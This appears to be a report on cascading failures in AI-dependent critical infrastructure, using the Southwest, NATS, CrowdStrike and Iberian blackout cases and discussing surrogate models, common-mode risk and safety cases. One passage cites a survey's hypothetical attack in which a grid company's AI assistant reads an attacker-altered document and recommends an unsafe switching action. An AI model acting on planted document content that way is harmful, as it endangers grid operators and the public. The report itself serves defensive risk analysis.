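Southwest Airlines cancelled nearly 17,000 flights and stranded over two million passengers around Christmas 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The AI Incident Database lists the disruption and links to The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022). But the airline's program for reassigning crews after disruptions, which staff called SkySolver, was conventional optimisation software, not machine learning.

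#### What the software could solve

Southwest's flight crews generally work three-day sequences of flights, called pairings. If the airline cancels the first flight of a pairing, the crew may be in the wrong city for the remaining flights. SkySolver could reassign crews and flights as long as it had an up-to-date record of each crew's schedule. A separate program, Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told a Senate committee that Baker took little account of crews, so the two programs could produce conflicting plans.

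#### Why the cancellations outran it

The storm hit Denver and Chicago Midway, Southwest's two largest stations, at the same time. A quarter of the airline's flight crews start and end their work at these two airports, according to its chief operating officer's written testimony, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023). Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well before departure. This time it canceled many shortly before, and schedulers could not enter the changes fast enough. Without current crew schedules, the software could not reassign people.

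Suppose cancellations create 400 schedule changes an hour and staff can process 300. After ten hours, 1,000 changes are waiting, and a new one will take more than three hours to reach the software. Any flight due to leave before then will have departed, or lost its crew, before the software can help. A faster optimiser would not fix this, because the delay occurs before the changes reach it. Southwest's chief executive, whom Murray quotes, said the technology was "having to solve problems that were already in the past".

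Manual work then made the backlog worse. Crews spent hours on hold trying to reach schedulers, who had lost track of some crew members. On 26 December, Southwest decided to cut its flights by two-thirds for the next three days. The cuts led to fewer new changes and gave staff time to move crews and aircraft into position. Normal flying resumed on 30 December.

Southwest had spare pilots during the collapse. Murray says that between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers to reach another assignment, but that no extra schedulers were on reserve before the storm. The airline needed spare capacity in scheduling staff, phone lines and data entry to use its spare pilots. A roster optimiser that counts only pilots and flights would not reveal this shortage.

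#### What the airline and investigators said

Watterson wrote that the crew software "didn't stop working" and blamed the collapse mainly on poor preparation for winter. At the hearing, however, he said that the software had "a particular fault" and had been overwhelmed (U.S. Senate Commerce Committee transcript, 2023). According to his written testimony, it lacked a function for working through a large backlog of broken pairings.

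Murray put more blame on management. He said the union had warned about crew scheduling for years, and that a similar collapse in October 2021 had led to over 2,200 cancellations. He also said other airlines had used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, which suggests that how Southwest used the program mattered more than its algorithm. The airline had an interest in blaming the weather, and the union had an interest in blaming management, but an internal message supports part of the union's account. *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown*, published by The Air Current, quotes the head of crew scheduling telling employees during the collapse that the company had "been long aware of the limitations of our current tools".

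The U.S. Department of Transportation did not settle the dispute. It fined Southwest $140 million for poor customer service, late notifications and slow refunds, and closed a separate inquiry into unrealistic scheduling without making a finding.

Southwest Airlines' *December Disruption* describes two remedies: a software update for handling backlogs of broken crew schedules, and a group of employees trained to help schedulers in extreme weather. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) credited $11 million towards the airline's fine for investing $112.4 million in its control centre, including software for aircraft and crew recovery. Southwest had risen from sixth to third among the ten largest US airlines for punctuality, and from eighth to third for completing flights. These rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, so they don't show whether the new software could handle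 another mass cancellation.

A machine-learning model would have had the same out-of-date crew schedules, and might have assigned, with high confidence, people who were in another city. Before relying on any recovery planner, an operator should test it with a large backlog and late records, and measure how many changes its staff can enter per hour.

### Ranking the losses that would hurt a grid most

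Grid planners use fast models to help choose which losses to simulate in full. These models may be surrogates, which developers train to imitate a slower simulator.

*A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power–Communication Networks* (Roy and Hylviu, 2026) presents a surrogate model for a standard 118-bus test grid and a linked communication network, which together have 446 components. In 10,446 cases, a simulator calculated how far the loss of one to four components would spread. The surrogate learned to predict the severity from 13 facts available before the simulation, such as the number of failed components and the share of links cut between the two networks.

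On cases held out of training, the surrogate's ranking had a correlation of 0.849 with the simulator's, where 1 is a perfect match. The surrogate was also about 158 times faster. On the laptop used for the study, simulating every possible loss of three components would take about 89 hours, while the surrogate would need about 34 minutes. A utility with a hundred processors could run the full simulation in about an hour, so the surrogate is more useful for larger grids and for combinations of four or more losses.

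#### How a high correlation hides a missed worst case

The correlation covers the whole ranking, but planners care mostly about the worst cases. The held-out set had about 2,090 cases, so the worst 5% were about 104. The surrogate put only 38 of these (36.5%) in its own worst 5%, so engineers who ran the full simulation only on that group would have missed the other 66.

The surrogate also ranked individual components by the average severity of the cases that included them. Its correlation with the simulator was 0.838, but only three of its top ten components were in the simulator's top ten. A simple rule based on a component's number of connections, with a bonus for gateways between the networks, identified five of the simulator's top ten, despite a correlation of only 0.599.

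One component, a measuring device labelled PMU12, ranked 4th in the simulator but 247th in the surrogate. It looked unimportant because it had no connections in the graph that supplied the surrogate's inputs. Engineers working down the surrogate's list would have had to check more than half of the components before reaching it.

An error this large hardly changes the correlation. For n components, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a component's two ranks. If a ranking of 446 components were perfect except that it put PMU12 247th instead of 4th, the correlation would still be 0.996. If the most critical component were ranked last and the others stayed in order, it would be 0.987.

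Roy and Hylviu recommend using the surrogate for broad screening and the simulator to check cases before anyone decides what to protect. As with unflagged pumps, planners should also check a random sample of low-ranked cases, along with every case that engineers consider dangerous or that a simple rule flags as dangerous. They should judge the surrogate by how many of the worst cases it finds for a given amount of simulation.

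#### Why agreement with a simulator is not enough

The study measures agreement with a simulator, not with a real grid. The simulator spreads failures through the dependencies its designers wrote down. If two control centres rely on the same telecommunications cable and nobody has entered that fact, the simulator will treat their links as independent, and even a surrogate that matches it perfectly will make the same mistake. A simulator could have included the loss of FirstEnergy's alarms in the 2003 blackout only if someone had listed the alarm software as a component.

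The simulator's component rankings from different samples of cases had an average correlation of 0.854 with each other. This shows how repeatable the rankings are, but they can still be wrong if the simulator makes the same error every time.

If the simulator's ranking had a correlation of 0.7 with the real severity of failures, the surrogate, which has a correlation of 0.849 with the simulator, could have a correlation with real severity anywhere from 0.22 to 0.97. To narrow that range, a utility could replay its past disturbances in the simulator and compare the results with what happened. Large blackouts are rare, so most of these comparisons would involve small failures.

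#### Deciding where to add capacity

A learned model can also recommend where to put spare capacity. In *TANGCO*, Irsoy, Akoglu and Yagan (2026) trained a neural network to divide a fixed amount of spare capacity among the nodes of a network. Their simulator disables random nodes and passes each one's load to its neighbours, which fail if their total load exceeds their capacity. The method did better than the best of four hand-designed rules in 40 of 45 tests on the layouts of real power, road, air and internet networks.

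The gains can be small in absolute terms. In one test on the US power grid's layout, a version trained in advance on artificial networks nearly doubled the average share of nodes that survived, from 2.2% to 4.2%, but about 96% still failed. The simulator also simplifies how electricity behaves by dividing a failed node's load equally among its neighbours, whereas power in a real grid divides according to the electrical properties of the lines.

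Irsoy and colleagues' method maximises average survival after random failures and does not cover deliberate attacks or worst cases. Suppose one plan keeps 90% of a network working after 99 out of 100 possible failures but loses everything after the remaining one, while a second plan always keeps 85% working. The optimiser would choose the first plan because its average is higher, at 89.1%. A utility that could not accept a total blackout would have to add a rule, such as "at least 80% of the network must survive every failure we test".

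## Stopping one error from disabling several services

Spare capacity helps a single service survive a failure. An error disables more services when more of them fail at the start, as in a common-mode failure, or when each failure causes more failures in turn, as in a cascade.

### How far a failure spreads

Suppose k services fail at first and each failure causes r more on average. The first k failures cause kr more, those cause another kr², and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is k + kr + kr² + … = k/(1 − r).

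| Further failures caused by each failure (r) | Expected total if one service fails at first | Expected total if four fail at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 |

If r is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can continue until there is little left to fail. Small changes in r matter most when it is close to 1. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the expected damage. An optimiser that removes a little slack from each of several services could therefore greatly increase the harm from one failure.

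Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, about 45% of first failures cause no others, but about 12% lead to cascades that disable ten or more services. A region could therefore have several minor incidents in a row and still be at risk of a major one.

The formula assumes that r stays the same, that each failure spreads independently, and that there are always more services to fail. None of these assumptions holds for real infrastructure. Losing electricity affects almost every other service, while losing one railway line affects few. As crews and reserves run out, r tends to rise, so the formula can underestimate a long cascade. It can also give a total of 20 failures for a town with only 12 services. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing precautions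 than for predicting the size of a disaster.

A shared model, supplier or cloud service raises k. Less slack raises r. Faster automatic action also raises r because it leaves staff less time to intervene. Early detection can lower both k and r. If four waterworks are due to install the same faulty update on different days and the first notices the fault within hours, the other three can refuse the update, and k falls from four to one. If a waterworks warns a hospital that its water supply will stop in six hours, the hospital can bring in water by tanker, which lowers r.

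### Backups that share a weakness

Suppose a control room has two alarm channels, each out of order 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out of order 0.01% of the time. The beta-factor model, a standard method in reliability engineering, assumes instead that a fixed share, β, of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both.

If β is 10%, shared causes disable both channels 0.1% of the time. Each channel's other failures occur 0.9% of the time and coincide by chance about 0.008% of the time. Both channels are therefore down together about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times the figure for independent channels. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would still leave all three down together 0.10% of the time. Keeping two channels and halving β to 5% would lower the figure to 0.06%.

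Engineers can rarely measure β at one site. In this example, weekly tests would find both channels out of order at once about once in 18 years. Engineers therefore have to use records pooled from many sites or their own judgement. A single value of β can also be misleading, because two channels in separate buildings might fail together in every software error but almost never in a fire.

For learned models, a quicker way to check for shared errors is to test them on a stored set of confirmed faults. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 faults. If their errors are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have 12 in common, the second model catches only eight of the first one's 20 misses, instead of about 16. This can happen even with models from different suppliers, for example because both were trained on the same public recordings.

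### Three large failures

The lessons of the following three failures apply to machine-learning systems that rely on duplicate software, widely used suppliers or the public power supply, although investigators did not trace any of the failures to an AI model's error.

#### UK air traffic control, August 2023

On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace stopped working. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

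The software had to find the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. A European system had added extra waypoints to the flight plan, and the software correctly rejected two of them as exit points because they were not in the original. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match and produced a route that left the UK before entering it. Because this was impossible, the software shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

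The main system and the backup had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. For this kind of error, β was effectively 100%, since any plan that stopped one would stop the other. The manufacturer and NATS, the air traffic company, said the backup was mainly for hardware failures. The manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the system should not have been designed to send the backup a plan that had just stopped the main system.

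The software had already processed more than 15 million plans without this problem occurring. Even with that record, the true failure rate could plausibly have been one in five million, or one failure every 20 months at roughly three million plans a year. NATS had specified how the software should handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer left that logic out of the code, and testing did not reveal the omission.

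Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the computer typically handled 800 in a busy hour. The control system held four hours of processed plans, which gave engineers some time, but the engineer who had to restart the plan-processing system was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Each time engineers reconnected that system, a queue sent it the same plan and it shut down again. They did not call the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

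According to NATS, automatic processing stopped at 08:32 and returned at 14:32. If engineers had called the manufacturer after one hour and the rest of the repair had taken the same time, the system could have been back by about 11:30, before the tightest limit of 30 flights an hour began at 13:00.

NATS reports that about 75% of planned flights operated and that there were no safety incidents. But the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff entering data manually, at £10.75 million a year, could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity in the busiest seven months. Even if these staff prevented the entire cost of such a failure, employing them would break even only if a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also argued that so much manual entry would produce more errors.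 The review panel accepted that the extra staff were not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

#### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a configuration update to its software on customers' Windows computers. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the update crippled millions of devices. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare services among the affected users.

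CrowdStrike's investigation found that a new type of detection rule could refer to 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type had caused no trouble because they accepted any value for the last input, so the program never had to read it. The July update required a particular value, and the computers crashed when the program tried to read an input that didn't exist. The software that checked updates before release was also written for 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty file. The company's product uses machine learning to detect attacks, but this failure was in conventional code.

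In the formula, k was in the millions. Even if no failed computer had disrupted another (r = 0), many services would have stopped. Barriers between a bank and an airline could not have helped, because both had installed the same software. A standby server running that software also gave little protection.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that by 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of programs of the affected type online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. This number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Recovery was slow for many customers because staff had to repair crashed computers by hand.

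#### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout affected nearly 60 million people and that the last supplies returned after about 17 hours. Digital Substation, a trade publication, gives restoration times of 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and describes a cascade lasting about 90 seconds.

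A 49-member panel investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel's final report, summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that reduced output quickly or disconnected. Euronews (2026) reports that the panel called the system's inability to control high voltage a "key" factor, though not the only one.

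Generators normally disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. If a generator was helping to hold the voltage down, disconnecting it pushes the voltage higher and may cause others to disconnect. During such a collapse, each failure can cause more than one other failure, so r is above 1. Ninety seconds is also too short for staff to discuss and approve a response.

The blackout then disrupted other services. Trains and metros stopped, mobile phone networks failed as their batteries ran down, and some buildings lost water because their pumps had no electricity. Hospitals generally kept running on generators. How far a blackout spreads therefore depends partly on how long each service's backup power lasts. In a 16-hour blackout, a hospital with fuel for 24 hours keeps running, but a phone mast with a four-hour battery is out of service for 12 hours.

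UKERC, a British energy research centre, says that too much renewable energy did not cause the blackout, although early explanations often blamed renewables. The final report took almost 11 months. If a future blackout involves an AI system, a confident explanation in the first week may be just as unreliable.

### AI's need for power and water

AI services run in data centres, which need electricity, telecommunications and often water for cooling. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a policy paper from the American Security Project, warns that disruptions at data centres could cause failures in other critical systems. For example, a blackout could stop a data centre whose models help engineers to restore the grid. A data centre with only 12 hours of generator fuel would have shut down before Spain fully restored its supply after the 2025 blackout.

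Data centres can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage drops. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, switched to their own backup power almost simultaneously. Demand suddenly fell, the voltage rose, and grid operators had to bring it back down. The data centres' protection systems had responded to the same disturbance in similar ways, which can happen even when data centres don't depend on one another.

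The automatic response in Virginia protected the data centres but disturbed the grid. The UK flight-plan software protected controllers from bad data but delayed hundreds of thousands of passengers. Engineers who design a protective action for one service should therefore work out what would happen if every similar site took it at once.

Pendleton and colleagues add that AI may gradually replace staff, leaving fewer people who could step in during a failure. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks they still struggle to manage. They argue that operators should add protection now, before AI becomes so embedded that changes are impractical or too expensive. Their argument is a good reason to check dependencies before signing a contract, but it isn't evidence of how likely a large failure is.

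### What the incident record contains

This report contains no confirmed example of a maintenance or fault-detection model starting a cascade across several sectors. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because if a model cancels an inspection and a pump later fails, the operator may record only the pump failure.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed research on the security risks of frontier AI in critical infrastructure. They define frontier AI as large, general-purpose systems such as language models and agents. Of the 226 sources they kept, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack or defence, but only 23 with failures that spread between systems. They call the evidence on such failures "comparatively sparse" and attribute this to the difficulty of observing and confirming them.

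These numbers are counts of publications, not incidents. The survey also excluded accidental failures unless they involved security concerns, such as misuse or loss of control, so it could have left out a cascade that began with an ordinary error in a vibration model.

Thapa and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could make failures spread:

- A fault in a shared model could affect many operators at once.
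- Software could pass a bad forecast from one system to another faster than staff can check it.
- Several automated protection systems could react to one another and make a disturbance worse.

The main example is hypothetical, though each step in it is plausible. A grid company's AI assistant reads a document that an attacker has altered and recommends an unsafe switching action, which a tired operator accepts. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays the recovery.

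Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step in a chain of failures does not automatically support the whole chain. They discuss far larger disasters, but the point applies here too. Drift can make models miss faults, operators sometimes trust faulty tools, and blackouts stop trains, but those facts don't establish how often one leads to the next.

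### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The forecast covers AI in "cyber-physical systems", which include industrial control equipment, robots and drones.

According to Gartner, as reported by Express Computer, electricity networks increasingly use AI to balance supply and demand, and a predictive model that mistook normal demand for instability could disconnect parts of the grid or cut off customers across a region or a whole country. Gartner analyst Wam Voster said the cause might be a flawed update or a misplaced decimal point rather than an attack. He added that even developers can't always predict how a small configuration change will affect a complex model.

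Gartner published this forecast as a press release. CybersecAsia criticises it for not fully disclosing a method, and warns that suppliers' marketing can easily amplify such predictions. The forecast is also hard to check because it gives no probability and does not define how much infrastructure must stop, or for how long. Readers could disagree about whether a two-hour regional power cut is enough to confirm it or a national blackout is needed.

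CybersecAsia argues that poor management of automated systems is a greater danger than AI itself. It quotes Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, who says one mistake can spread widely if the accounts that programs use to log in to one another have too many permissions. This is a reasonable concern, but Keeper Security sells products for managing such access. Rob Demain, head of the security company e2e-assure, is closer to Gartner's view. He warns that drift could lead to unsafe decisions if AI recommendations override manual checks.

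The CrowdStrike update supports part of Gartner's argument, because a small configuration error disrupted services in many countries. It doesn't support Gartner's predicted date or the claim that AI will be the cause. Gartner's scenario would require a model with enough control to disconnect a large part of a grid, no external limit on that action, and staff who fail to override it in time. People usually decide whether to act on a maintenance model's output, so these models are a less likely cause than the balancing models in Gartner's example.

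Even if the forecast were well founded, the risk for any one country would be much smaller than it sounds. If each of the G20's 19 member countries had a 1.2% chance of such a shutdown every year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one shutdown in three years would be about 50%. In that case, a utility planning for its own country should use the 1.2%. Gartner provides neither probability, so the forecast is better treated as a scenario to prepare for than as an estimate of risk.

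### Five steps that limit the damage

#### Map shared dependencies

An operator can start by listing what each important service needs, including models, training data, cloud services, update systems, telecommunications, power and repair crews. It should do the same for each fallback. The lists should go beyond direct suppliers, because two competing suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company.

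For every shared item, the operator should ask how many services would be affected if it stopped, and how many if it kept running but gave wrong results. Thapa and colleagues note that tools for listing the components of AI systems are still immature, and that knowing where a component came from does not prove it behaves safely.

A single utility can't see which suppliers its neighbours use, so a regulator or government agency may have to combine the maps. It should restrict access to the combined map because an attacker could use it too. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, with CISA leading the sector's cybersecurity. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the designation would make federal resources available,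 but other agencies already have roles in AI policy, which could complicate the choice of a lead agency.

#### Diversify where a joint failure would be worst

Suppose ten waterworks use the same model, and there is a 2% chance each year that a bad update disables it. If five of them switch to an unrelated model with the same risk, the average number of waterworks affected each year stays at 0.2. The chance that at least one waterworks is affected almost doubles, to about 4%, but the chance that all ten lose their model in the same year falls from 2% to 0.04%. Switching is worthwhile if the five unaffected waterworks can lend crews or water to the others.

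Software diversity costs money because each version needs its own testing and maintenance. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but cited cost as the main obstacle to doing so more widely. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic organisation that used different backup software for flight plans. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) records the review of software diversity as complete, but completing the review does not mean that the flight-plan backup now runs different software.

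A cheaper option is to make the backup simpler than the main system, like the fixed vibration trip described earlier. Designers can also prevent the backup from receiving an input that has disabled the main system. NATS objected that its software could not determine whether one flight plan or many were faulty, and the manufacturer said that losing a message could corrupt later updates to the same plan. A design that sets a plan aside would therefore have to hold any later messages about that flight until someone had checked the plan.

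#### Stagger updates

After the 2024 failure, CrowdStrike began releasing this type of update in stages. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024), an update must pass a test on a small group of computers before CrowdStrike extends it to successively larger groups, and CrowdStrike withdraws it if a problem appears.

If a supplier has 1,000 sites and sends an update to ten of them first, a defect that crashes every site it reaches disables ten instead of 1,000. But if the defect affects only one site in 100, the first ten have less than a 10% chance of including an affected site. The supplier would need to start with about 300 sites to have a 95% chance.

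The supplier also has to wait long enough between stages and, as with any update, test the model on recorded faults. This is because a crash is obvious within minutes, but it may take months to discover that the model misses a type of fault. Urgent security updates can't wait that long, so the contract should separate them from model updates and let the operator delay the model updates. Neighbouring utilities that share a supplier can agree to update in different groups, and a main system and its backup should never update at the same time. Each site needs a tested way to roll back updates.

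#### Limit automatic action

The operator can cap how much a model may do without a person's approval. For example, a grid company might let a model disconnect no more than 1% of demand in any ten minutes. If the model wrongly classifies normal demand as instability, the other 99% stays connected while staff investigate. The cap has to be in separate software or equipment that the model can't change.

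The cap should apply only to the learned model. Capping conventional protection as well could be dangerous, because in a collapse that takes 90 seconds, it may need to disconnect a large amount of demand immediately, using rules that engineers have tested in advance. If several utilities use the same model, they also need to add up their caps, since ten companies that each disconnect 100 megawatts at the same moment remove 1,000 megawatts of demand from the grid.

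Many data centres and generators may disconnect at the same voltage, so one fault could disconnect all of them together. Grid operators can reduce this risk by requiring them to stay connected through brief disturbances and by staggering the times at which they disconnect or return.

#### Hold joint exercises

An operator can use its own drill to test whether its staff can work without a model. But the railway, the phone company and the waterworks have to practise together to find out whether they are all counting on the same generator supplier. The exercise should preferably include a scenario in which several of their usual tools fail at once.

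UK aviation held its first industry-wide exercise in February 2025, and the Civil Aviation Authority says organisers are planning one every year. By December 2025, 32 of the review's 34 recommendations were either complete or part of continuing work. One of the two still open was to improve NATS's contingency arrangements, for which the regulator had asked for more evidence. The regulator credits NATS's response to another incident, on 30 July 2025, with preventing disruption on the scale of 2023. A single incident is limited evidence, because the two failures may not have been equally hard to fix.

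A useful exercise produces response times that participants can compare with how long their reserves would last. Organisers might announce at 08:30 that a shared model has been giving wrong results since midnight and that mobile phones have stopped working. They can then measure how long each organisation takes to work out which decisions are affected, reach the supplier and switch to its fallback. If an organisation's reserves would run out before its fallback starts, it has to speed up the fallback or increase the reserves, and the next exercise should test whether the change worked.

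## Showing regulators that the system is safe enough

Before relying on a model, an operator may have to persuade a regulator, an insurer or its own board that doing so is safe enough. Engineers in nuclear power and railway signalling often do this with a safety case, which is a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated job in stated conditions.

### A safety case for a pump-monitoring model

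A waterworks with 200 pumps might want a model to choose which bearings technicians inspect first, while still inspecting every pump at least every three months. It might claim that using the model to schedule inspections does not increase customers' risk of losing water through a pump failure. Claiming that the model is 95% accurate would be poor evidence of safety, because it doesn't show whether anyone's water supply is at risk.

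The argument has to explain why the claim holds even when the model is wrong. Each row of the table is one step.

| Argument | Evidence | Conditions that void it |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds most bearing damage at least 20 days before failure | Tests on pumps and dates kept out of training, listed by type of fault, and a one-year trial | Retraining, a new type of bearing, or three misses in the last ten confirmed faults |
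| When the model misses a fault, a fixed vibration trip stops the pump and a standby takes over | Test records for the trip and standby, and a check that the trip and model share no sensor or power supply | A failed trip test, or a standby that is out of service |
| Staff notice a silent outage within an hour and take readings by hand | Timed drills on day and night shifts | A drill that takes too long, or a cut in staff |
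| Inspections find damage that the sensors can't register | A list of those faults and the inspection records | Longer gaps between inspections, or a fault that is not on the list |

If any condition in the last column occurs, the waterworks returns to its old inspection schedule until engineers have revised the case.

The safety case is easier to defend if it depends little on the model. Suppose six pumps a year develop serious bearing faults, the model catches 80% in time, and the trip fails to act on 1% of the rest. Ignoring inspections, a bearing would wreck a pump about once in 83 years if the errors are independent, or about once in 17 years if the model caught nothing. A waterworks that can accept one wrecked pump in 17 years only has to show that the model doesn't cause more faults or interfere with the trip, and doesn't need to prove how many faults the model finds.

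The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so they may look only for evidence that supports its claim. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The aircraft was conventional, but a utility could make the same assumption about a model that has run for years without an obvious failure. An independent reviewer should therefore try to disprove the safety case's claim.

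### What tests without failures can prove

If a model has a probability p of missing a fault, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this p is about 3/n. Showing that a model misses fewer than 1 fault in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. If the model misses one fault, the number rises to about 47,000.

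Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system acting correctly when needed. The main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection that acts only occasionally, each level limits the probability that the protection fails when it is needed. The last column below assumes six real faults a year, as at the waterworks.

| Level | Highest permitted chance of failure | Trials needed without a failure | Time to collect them |
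|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 5 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 years |

A model that misses 20% of faults can't reach even SIL 1, however long the test lasts.

Only faults count as trials when measuring how often a model misses faults. A million readings from healthy pumps provide no evidence about this, and 30,000 readings from one failing bearing are closer to one trial than to 30,000. Simulated faults are plentiful, but they show only how the model handles the simulator's version of a fault. Retraining produces a different model, so strictly speaking, the count of trials starts again from zero.

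Conventional equipment avoids some of these problems. Testing 2,500 identical relays every month provides 30,000 trials a year. For conventional software, the standards rely mainly on a disciplined development process, in which engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A learned model has no separate code for each type of fault to which they could trace a requirement.

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC) reached a similar conclusion in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They write that no method currently exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance. They suggest getting that assurance from the surrounding design, for example by having conventional software limit the AI's output. At the waterworks, a fixed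 rule could prevent the model from delaying any inspection beyond three months.

International standards on this are incomplete. The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety can describe methods but not set requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 would set them, but it was still in development in 2025. Under the technical report's classification, a maintenance model that is separate from the trip would usually count as AI with an indirect effect on a safety function, for instance because it makes the trip act more often.

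### Nuclear plants

The three regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has.

| | People can check the output before acting | There is little time or ability to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3, such as AI that helps to maintain safety systems | Region 4, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

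This grid can understate the risk of maintenance models. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system that reduces maintenance on a plant's turbine, which is not a safety system. Less maintenance could cause more false turbine trips, which shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its protection system. If unplanned shutdowns rise from one a year to three, the same protection system has three times as many chances to fail.

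If an AI system has no standard of its own, the regulators would expect the operator to find the closest existing standards, identify what they don't cover and add protection for those gaps. The regulators also recommend using the simplest suitable technology, which will sometimes mean not using AI. The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval in one country doesn't bind regulators in the others.

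#### What the regulators have done since

ONR has concentrated on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and regulators work through how to assure a new technology before anyone deploys it widely. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the first, which came before the joint paper and included a mock safety, security and environment case. ONR (2026) then reported on a seven-month project covering two applications of computer vision and data classification. ONR has also worked with the safety consultancy Adelard on two research reports, one on characterising the safety of AI technologies and one setting out a route map for regulating and deploying them.

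In October 2024, the US NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found them "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that might need clarification. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the guides on safety-related software were adequate but might need additional guidance for AI, and there was another gap in training and human factors. The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on AI that analyses text, such as reports of plant events. This would help regulators with their own work, but it provides little evidence about how they would judge an AI model for pumps.

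It is less clear what Canada's regulator has added since 2024. A workshop in Toronto in autumn 2025 was part of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's project on real-time monitoring. According to the American Nuclear Society, participants in that project developed a specific use of AI and a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. The mock case is more relevant to a pump model than the work on text, but it doesn't commit any regulator to approving a real one.

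Recent US documents can be confusing because they call AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026. The term can mean an ordinary anomaly detector as well as the most capable systems.

### Aviation and rail

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to require more evidence the more people rely on the AI. EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

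Inspections verify a predictive maintenance model's alarms, but when the model raises no alarm, nobody checks whether it is right unless scheduled inspections continue. An airline that uses the model only to add inspections could therefore have a good argument that it does not need qualification, while an airline that uses it to skip inspections would not.

EASA also divides AI into four levels, from Level 0, which has no link to decisions, to Level 3, in which people have little or no chance to intervene in real time. A model that advises a maintenance planner would probably be Level 1, and one that cancels inspections under a planner's supervision would probably be Level 2. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and wants organisations to define that person's training, responsibility and means of overriding the system.

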